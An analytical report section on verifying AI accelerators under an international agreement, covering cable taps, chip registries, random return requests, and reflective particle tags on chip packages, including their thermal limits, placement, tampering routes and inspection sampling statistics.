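Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the assumption that rival states will never fully trust the same chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, support this with a survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. One of the attacks in that survey is swapping the die inside a package, which nobody can fix with a software update. (They also mention the alternative of tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators, citing a 2026 work by Happel.)

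Cankaya would therefore watch the cables that connect the accelerators to the outside world:

1. A network tap on each cable computes hashes of the traffic, which serve as short fingerprints of the data.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the host an identical copy, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The host must supply the original data to a closed group of computers inside its own facility, which check it against the hashes.
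4. Computers trusted by the host, the inspector and a third party each rerun the work and compare their answers. They release a result only if they agree.

The inspector and the host both rely on the splitter. In its simplest form it is only two strands of glass fused together, so either side can confirm under a microscope that it contains no circuits.

This system relies on continuous monitoring rather than seals. Guards, cameras or other sensors watch who enters the data center, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, and the outer perimeter. Inspectors check seals only occasionally, on random samples, and only "if present." Cankaya accepts seals and PUFs as an additional layer of defense but never as the only one, because neither side knows the other's full capabilities and an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the equipment.

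Cankaya, Petrie and Aarne all recommend several layers of protection and rely on a cheater's fear of being caught even once. Their designs differ mainly in what happens after a seal fails. A host who gets through a flexHEG device's enclosure and extracts the key can sign false reports, whereas a host who opens an accelerator in Cankaya's system still has to get data past the taps while guards are watching.

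For rival states in the next few years, Cankaya's caution seems justified, since no one has shown that a seal on AI hardware can withstand tampering by a state. But continuous guarding is a large commitment, and the system still has unsolved problems. The host might send data out by radio or through the power lines instead of the tapped cables. Cankaya thinks inspectors could limit such leaks to less than a few thousand bits per second but probably not eliminate them. The design by Cankaya and colleagues also does not include a search for undeclared accelerators, and taps on a declared building cannot detect accelerators that the host put somewhere else.

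Tags and seals could still help inspectors in such a system keep count of the accelerators, notice any that are missing from the building, and protect their own equipment. Cankaya wants inspectors to check a random sample of taps to see whether the host, the inspector or someone else made each one, and tags are meant for this kind of identification. A tap can sit in an ordinary metal box, so an existing loop seal might fit it without the difficulties of sealing a chip package.

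### A registry of chips

Inspectors could keep count of accelerators with a registry. Ansari describes one that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from factory to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Chips are easier to track this way than most goods because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could make the relevant types. But a state that builds its own factories outside the agreement would escape the registry.

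Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners for the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Ideally, it would include chips resold between foreign countries, but this would require resellers and foreign governments to cooperate. The bureau already requires foreign data centers in one approval program to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so parts of a registry could extend this practice.

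Some proposals would keep the registry on a blockchain, a shared record whose entries are very hard to change. That could help rival states trust that nobody has rewritten an old entry. A blockchain would not stop an owner from reporting a false location or putting a registered number on a different chip.

A tag would strengthen this link if the registry stored the tag's reference reading with the serial number. Images for a million accelerators would take up only about 5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, even if each file were as large as BDM's for the reflective particle tag. Collecting trustworthy images would be harder, especially for accelerators already in use, because comparing later readings with the first can only reveal changes made after the first reading.

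A registry also reveals how much computing power a state has and where. Ansari notes warnings that oppressive governments could misuse a registry. States that object to inspectors following individual warheads may well object to this disclosure too.

### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a way to check a registry without visiting data centers. The bureau would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send in those chips. An owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to get a chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established courier. Staff would compare the chip's identifiers with the export and inventory records, then return it. A late or missing chip, or signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or an on-site inspection.

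Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, although nobody yet uses it for export controls. The burden on owners should be modest. An owner of 2,000 accelerators already replaces about nine a year, at the supercomputing center's rate, and the bureau could lend a substitute while it has the original. The embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

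Bringing the chip to the inspector is a great advantage because she can examine it with her own instruments and without the host present, as the IAEA does with metal seals in Vienna. This rules out hidden connections to a genuine chip elsewhere and makes it much harder for the host to tamper with her reader.

The serial number is the weak point because an owner can change it. Suppose an owner in Singapore has secretly sold accelerator 7 to a buyer in China, and the bureau asks to see it. If the staff check only a printed number, he can relabel accelerator 12, which is the same model, as 7 and send it in. When it comes back, he changes the label again. The bureau has learned only that he owns at least one accelerator of that model.

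As a remedy, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that on-site inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen, then switch the chip on and have it prove its identity cryptographically. Accelerator 12 would respond with its own key, regardless of its label. For a working chip with a well-protected key, this is probably better evidence than a tag, because the key is in the die and a tag is usually on the outside.

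A tag would help most when the chip can't respond to a challenge. An owner who has sold accelerator 7 might send in a dead chip with the same number and say that it broke last week. The embassy couldn't challenge the dead chip, but it could compare its tag with the reference reading. A tag would also help an embassy without a suitable server, or an inspector who suspects that someone has copied the keys.

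The tag has to be on the package itself to work. The part a technician removes from a server is often a module, a small board with the package soldered to it, and the serial number may be on the board. If the tag is also on the board, an owner could sell the package and keep the tagged board.

The short deadline would make a good tag more effective, because the owner doesn't know in advance which chips the bureau will request. If he has sold 1,000 accelerators and copying a tag takes a week, he can't wait for a request to start copying. He would have to record every tag before the sale and prepare 1,000 copies, most of which he would never use.

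A tag would not reveal that the owner had retrieved the genuine chip from a buyer. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a cooperative buyer could return accelerator 7 well within two days. The courier requirement is meant to make such a return harder, but the owner could smuggle the chip into Singapore first and hand it to the courier there, and the embassy would still receive the right chip and tag on time.

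## What changes on a chip package: size, heat, access and numbers

Sandia designed the reflective particle tag for rocket motors, which have plenty of bare surface and spend most of their time in storage. A chip package is smaller, hotter and usually enclosed in a server. One illustrative package holds a verification chip that draws 1 watt, in a molded body 10 millimeters square. Another holds an AI accelerator that draws 1,200 watts, under a metal lid 50 millimeters square. A cold plate, which is a metal block with liquid running through it, covers the lid.

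### Adhesion

In 2010 Merkle and colleagues tested how firmly the tag's resin sticks to microchips and circuit boards, as well as metals, ceramic and clear plastic. They lightly roughened each surface, wiped it with alcohol, and cured a thin layer of resin on it, with a small plunger embedded in the resin. Then they measured the force needed to pull the plunger out.

The historical mixture, with 72 percent hematite by weight, was the weakest of the four that Merkle and colleagues tried, although it was the most consistent at room temperature. Its average strength was below 2.5 pounds per square inch on every surface, including microchips. Some mixtures with less hematite, or none, were several times stronger. The team also tested the historical mixture at −41 and +71 °C. It tended to hold somewhat better when warm, but the results varied. Resin generally held better on organic surfaces, so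 it should hold better on a molded chip than on a metal lid. The team thought most of the variation came from uneven curing.

If 2.5 pounds per square inch applied to a whole tag 15 millimeters square, a pull of about 4 newtons would break it, roughly the weight of a 400-gram object. A tag this weak may still be suitable, because Tolk wanted the tag to break into small pieces when someone peels it. For that to happen, the resin has to grip the surface more strongly than it holds itself together. The pull force alone doesn't show whether the resin broke or came off the surface.

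The two-part epoxy that the team considered as a replacement gave results 100 to 1,000 times higher, but in a different test, in which the team glued discs of each material to aluminum plugs and pulled the assembly apart. This stresses the material differently from pulling a plunger out of a thin layer, so Merkle and colleagues wrote that nobody could compare the figures until someone ran the plunger test on the epoxy.

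In the epoxy test, the samples usually broke inside the epoxy rather than at the surface, including on circuit board, which is the behavior a tag needs. However, the team did not run this test on microchips or above room temperature.

### Above 50 °C

The ultraviolet-cured resin changes from stiff to rubbery at 50 °C, its glass transition temperature. Curing links its molecules into a network, so it does not melt. Merkle and colleagues found that the resin lost only 0.6 percent of its weight by 325 °C and began to decompose above 400 °C.

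Chips often run hotter than 50 °C. Manufacturers commonly rate ordinary chips for surroundings of up to 70 or 85 °C, and the silicon in a busy processor may reach 90 °C. The outside of a well-cooled accelerator is cooler. CoolIT's *4000W Coldplate Technical Brief* (2025) reports that the company's own laboratory tests found a thermal resistance of less than 0.009 °C per watt between the hottest point on the case and the incoming liquid. This suggests that at 1,200 watts the lid would be at most 11 °C warmer than the liquid, or about 51 °C with liquid entering at 40 °C. A tag on that lid could cross the glass transition every time the accelerator went from idle to full load.

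Soldering is far hotter. Lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, and factories typically heat the whole package to around 245 °C. The resin would probably survive this chemically, but a flake can turn even if the resin loses no weight.

A flake is too light to turn under its own weight in rubbery resin. Uneven expansion is a more serious concern, because the resin, the hematite and the package expand by different amounts when heated. Heat might also restart curing in partly cured resin, causing the resin to shrink. According to Smartt and colleagues, the docking reader measures a flake's tilt to within 1.7 degrees and its position to within 6.7 micrometers, so larger changes could alter the picture.

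Some movement is harmless. If a copper lid is 50 °C warmer at one reading than at another, a 15-millimeter tag bonded to it grows by about 13 micrometers, or less than 0.1 percent. The flakes at its edges move about 6 micrometers away from the center, which is close to the reader's limit, but software can correct for this because the tag expands evenly in each direction.

Before anyone relies on the tag, a laboratory should run tagged packages through thousands of heating and cooling cycles, keep a second group hot for months, and put a third through soldering. It should read every tag before and after at the same temperature and measure how far the scores of genuine tags fall. That drop determines how low the inspector must set her threshold.

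The laboratory should also try to peel off a warm tag. Stiff resin tends to shatter, but a rubbery film might come away whole, and someone could then transfer it to another chip. The historical mixture was no weaker at 71 °C, well above its glass transition, which is somewhat reassuring. But the test measured only force, not whether the layer came off in one piece.

If soldering does scramble the flakes, the inspector could use this to detect whether the host has unsoldered a tagged verification chip. Unsoldering requires heating the chip past 217 °C, which would disturb the pattern. The inspector would need to take her reference reading after the factory had soldered the chip in place.

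### Under the cold plate

The most obvious place for a tag is the middle of the lid, but on an accelerator that is where the heat comes out. The thermal resistance of a flat layer is

*R* = *L* / (*kA*),

where *L* is its thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Smartt and colleagues planned for tags several hundred micrometers thick. For a 15-millimeter square of resin 0.5 millimeters thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter-kelvin,

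*R* = 0.0005 / (0.2 × 0.015²) ≈ 11 K/W.

Each watt passing through the tag therefore requires a temperature difference of about 11 °C. Hematite conducts heat better than resin, but even if it made the tag five times as conductive, the resistance would still be 2.2 K/W, more than 200 times CoolIT's figure for a whole cold plate.

The tag would cover 9 percent of the lid. Pushing a proportional share of the heat, 108 watts, through plain resin would take a temperature difference of 1,200 °C, so the heat would instead flow sideways through the lid and around the tag. The tag would also hold the cold plate half a millimeter away from the rest of the lid. Filling that gap with thermal paste with a conductivity of 5 watts per meter-kelvin would add about 0.04 K/W of thermal resistance, making the lid 48 °C hotter at 1,200 watts.

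Spreading the tag thinly over the whole lid doesn't work either. A layer of resin less than 5 micrometers thick would double CoolIT's thermal resistance, and the flakes average at least 80 micrometers across. Petrie and Aarne likewise say that a tamper barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Newer accelerators leave even less margin. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the Rubin accelerator at 2,300 watts. The tag therefore has to go outside the heat's path, at the edge of the lid or on the substrate next to it.

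The verification chip can keep its tag on top. An 8-millimeter-square tag of the same thickness has a thermal resistance of about 39 K/W, so the chip would warm by at most 39 °C, even if its whole watt of heat went through the tag. Most of the heat would normally leave through the solder into the board, so the real increase should be much smaller. The designer would still have to measure it, because the added heat could push the resin past 50 °C.

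### Room for the tag and the reader

The standard tag is 15 millimeters square, larger than the top of the verification chip. A version 8 millimeters square has 28 percent of the area, so it would hold about 284 flakes if the full-size tag held 1,000. Counting positions as before, it could still form roughly 2 to the power of 3,300 distinguishable patterns. An accidental match would still be practically impossible, but a forger who places one flake per hour would finish in 12 days instead of six weeks. Smaller flakes would allow more to fit, but the tag reader would need sharper optics to measure them.

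Alignment marks and the strip that carries the tag's number also take up some of this small area. The docking reader would be awkward to use because its frame surrounds the tag and would have to stand on the circuit board among other components. The handheld reader is a better fit. In Smartt and colleagues' early design, it photographs a field about 20 millimeters wide, enough to include the whole package and some of the board. The inspector could then use the package's corners to position the reader to within the one millimeter that Tolk says it needs.

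The accelerator may have a strip of bare substrate a few millimeters wide beside the lid, with small capacitors on part of it. A tag 3 by 15 millimeters might fit there and would hold about 200 flakes. But the handheld reader works from 10 centimeters above the tag and lights it at an angle, so an overhanging cold plate would block the camera and the lamps.

To show the inspector such a tag in a liquid-cooled server, a technician would probably have to:

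1. Move the work to other machines and switch off the tray that holds the accelerator.
2. Disconnect the coolant lines, slide the tray out of the rack and open it.
3. Unscrew the cold plate and lift it off.
4. Clean away any thermal paste that has spread over the tag.

Afterwards he has to apply new paste, refit the cold plate with even pressure and check for leaks. Repeated cleaning could wear down the tag, although the optional clear overcoat Tolk describes would partly protect it from abrasion.

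This work is hard to avoid in the newest systems. NVIDIA describes the compute tray of its Vera Rubin system as fully liquid-cooled. According to the newsletter Global Semi Research, trays in NVIDIA's GB200 system have two large cold plates, whereas GB300 trays have six small ones, one for each processor. To expose one accelerator in a GB200 tray, a technician apparently had to uncover three processors.

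At one hour per accelerator, 300 readings would take 300 hours of a technician's time. Reading tags whenever a repair exposes them would take less time. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians would exchange about 450 out of 100,000 accelerators a year, more than the 300 readings. But these would not be a random sample, because the host decides which accelerators to report as broken and can leave out any he has tampered with.

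The verification chip's designers could make it easier to reach by mounting it near the front of the server, behind a small door in the cover, so that an inspector can read the tag while the accelerators keep running.

### Lid, edge and underside

The position of the tag also determines which kinds of tampering it can reveal. For the accelerator, the main options are as follows:

| Position of the tag | If the host unsolders the package | If the host pries off the lid | What the inspector needs to see it |
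|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the lid | Tag stays whole | Tag stays whole | Cold plate off |
| Across the seam between lid and substrate | Tag stays whole | Tag breaks | Probably cold plate off |
| From the substrate onto the board | Tag breaks | Tag stays whole | Clear space beside the package |
| Underside of the package | Heat may disturb the tag | Tag stays whole | Package off the board |

This ignores the possibility that the heat of unsoldering might disturb a tag in either of the top two positions. A tag on the underside is nearly useless, because the inspector would have to unsolder the accelerator to read it. The best option is a tag that runs from the lid across the substrate and onto the board, or two tags that together cover both joints.

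A host can still try to bypass a tag on the seam. A 15-millimeter tag covers only 7.5 percent of the 200-millimeter seam around the lid. Since the lid is rigid, he can't lift it without breaking the tag. But he could saw around the piece of lid under the tag, leave that piece in place, exchange the die, and fit a new lid with a matching notch. The inspector would have to notice the cut as well as check the tag. A continuous bead of hematite resin around the seam would make the bypass much harder, but the inspector would need about 14 images to cover it.

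The host could also try to reach the die from below, but he would have to cut through the board and the substrate. These carry the accelerator's wiring, so the accelerator would probably not work afterwards.

The molded verification chip has no lid or seam, so the host might instead slice off the top layer of the package, with the tag on it, and glue the slice onto another chip. The resin above the die may be only a few tenths of a millimeter thick, but that is enough to keep the tag intact. An inspector who looks only at the top might see nothing wrong.

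Because this chip runs cool, the inspector could prevent such a transfer by coating the whole package and a ring of the board around it with hematite resin. The host would then have to break the coating or go through the board from behind, so the inspector would need to protect the back of the board as well. Reading the coating would also take longer. Smartt and colleagues' early design could keep a 15-millimeter tag in focus if it tilted by up to 2 degrees or curved gently, with a radius of 10 centimeters, but the sides of a chip are vertical, so the inspector would have to photograph them separately. If the inspector has to cover the back of the board too, one of the larger enclosures may be simpler.

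### A die swapped before tagging

A tag on a chip package cannot reveal a swap made before tagging, just as a seal cannot reveal that a container already held a dummy when it was sealed. If the host replaces the die in a verification chip before the inspector tags the package, her reference reading will be of the outside of a package that already contains the wrong die, and every later reading will match.

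Tolk called substituting identical parts one of the easiest ways to defeat seals and verification equipment, and recommended reflective particle tags as a defense. A tag can protect a part only once it is applied, so the inspector wants to apply it as early as possible, but on chips early application conflicts with soldering.

If an inspector tags the package at the factory that closes it, she can watch the die being placed inside. The tag then has to survive soldering at another factory. If soldering changes the tag's pattern, she must take a new reference reading afterwards, and she can't use the old one to show that the package is still the same. Someone would have to guard the packages between the two readings.

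Tagging the chip after it is on the board avoids the heat but leaves the chip unprotected until then. If it is tagged in a data center, the host may already have owned it for years. In either case, the inspector needs another way to establish which die is inside. She could have the chip sign a random number with its private key, as in the check on exported servers, and store the public key with the reference image.

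Starting late also means that some chips may never enter the system. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could divert some components before anyone adds a guarantee processor to them. This would be harder if the processor were part of the accelerator's own die. Tags have the same weakness, since an inspector would have no reference reading for an accelerator that disappeared before it was tagged.

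Who applies the tag depends on the number of chips. For a few hundred verification chips, the inspector can mix and apply the resin while the host watches. Merkle and colleagues' epoxy takes about five minutes to set. At that pace, one person tagging 100,000 accelerators one at a time would need more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Factory staff or machines would have to apply the tags at that scale, with inspectors watching the line and keeping their own copies of the images. Tolk argued that designers should design the tag into the equipment from the start, which seems even more important for a chip than for a missile. A package designer could leave a bare strip for the tag and keep the cold plate clear of it.

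Inspectors can also open a random sample of packages before approving a batch. Opening 300 would cost $15,000 if they were verification chips at $50 each, or $9 million if they were accelerators at $30,000 each. If 1 percent of the batch had substituted dies, a sample of that size would have a good chance of including at least one, though a laboratory might still overlook a small change to the circuit.

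### Three hundred readings

Inspectors can't lift the cold plate off every accelerator, so they would have to rely on samples. Suppose a host has 100,000 tagged accelerators and has swapped 1 percent of them for other chips. If an inspector picks 300 at random, the chance that she picks at least one swapped accelerator is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

This assumes that she recognizes every swapped accelerator she reads. If she recognizes each one with probability *q*, the chance that she detects at least one in *n* readings falls to

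1 − (1 − 0.01*q*)ⁿ.

| Chance of recognizing a swapped accelerator (*q*) | Chance of at least one detection in 300 readings | Readings needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 95 percent | 299 |
| 90 percent | 93 percent | 332 |
| 50 percent | 78 percent | 598 |
| 10 percent | 26 percent | 2,995 |

The inspector can make up for mediocre detection by reading more tags, but only if her mistakes are independent of one another, which they may not be. If the host's method of transferring tags is equally likely to fool the reader every time or never, the average *q* is still 50 percent, but the chance of detection in 300 readings falls from 78 percent to about 48. It can never exceed 50 percent, even if she reads all 100,000 tags.

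The evidence about *q* comes from tests in which nobody tried to forge a tag. *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports a test that compared one image of each of 244 tags with a database of 4,932 images. At least 3.28 percent of the features agreed in each of the 1,005 comparisons that should have matched, and at most 0.46 percent agreed in each of the nearly 1.2 million that should not have. Any threshold between those two values therefore separated the two groups without error. The lowest scores among the true matches came from images that were out of focus.

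The team then set the software to reject any match that required shifting the image by at least 100 pixels, rotating it by at least 2 degrees, or changing its scale by at least 2 percent. With these limits, the software accepted all the genuine tags and none of the wrong ones. A warm copper lid would expand by much less than the 2 percent scale limit.

*q* should therefore be close to 100 percent if the host leaves a different random tag on a swapped accelerator, at least while the tags are in good condition. It could be much lower if he transfers the genuine tag and repairs a damaged corner. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledged that their software could not detect changes to small areas of a tag. They planned to find them by subtracting one aligned image from the other, but had not built that step.

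Sampling also works poorly when the host needs to swap only a few chips. If he has swapped ten accelerators out of 100,000, the inspector must read about 26,000 for a 95 percent chance of including one, even with perfect recognition. Ten accelerators may not matter much to a treaty on large-scale AI training, but one altered verification chip might falsify the reports from an entire rack. If one of a facility's 100 verification chips is altered, the inspector must read 95 of them for the same 95 percent chance, so she might as well read them all. The tags on these chips are easy for her to reach.

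### False alarms and failed readings

If the reader rejects one genuine tag in a thousand, as in the earlier container example, an inspection with 300 readings has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, which would cast suspicion on an honest host.

The inspector could decide to act only if at least two tags in the sample fail. This would reduce the chance of wrongly suspecting an honest host from 26 to about 4 percent. But if a host has swapped 1 percent of his accelerators, the chance of catching him would also fall, from 95 to about 80 percent, again assuming perfect recognition. Investigating each alarm by another method, such as a challenge to the chip's private key, would avoid that drop but cost more.

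BDM's threshold with a predicted false-rejection rate of one in a million would produce an average of only 0.1 false alarms in 100,000 readings. Nobody has shown that this rate would hold on a hot chip. Gonzales and colleagues' test accepted all 1,005 genuine matches, but the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 300 false alarms in 100,000 readings.

Some readings would also give no result because the system failed. At the 14 percent failure rate of Sandia's 2010 prototype, 14,000 of 100,000 accelerators would have no result after one reading each. Even if a perfect barcode eliminated the label failures, about 3,780 would still have none.

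With the prototype's labels, the inspector could resolve most of the 14,000 failures by trying again. If each attempt fails independently, 1,960 accelerators would still lack a result after a second attempt and about 274 after a third. Getting a result for every accelerator would take about 16,300 extra attempts, or more than 1,350 hours at five minutes each, during which the accelerators sit idle without their cold plates. But a scratched label might fail every time, and the inspector would then have to find the right reference image by hand.

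None of these failures counts as evidence of tampering, and a host could take advantage of that. Suppose the inspector skips any accelerator whose tag she can't read and picks another. The host can smear the labels on his 1,000 swapped accelerators, which would be hard to distinguish from 14,000 ordinary failures. She would never compare any of their tags, so her chance of detecting the swap would fall from 95 percent to zero. To prevent this, she has to keep every unreadable accelerator in her sample until she has identified it some other way.
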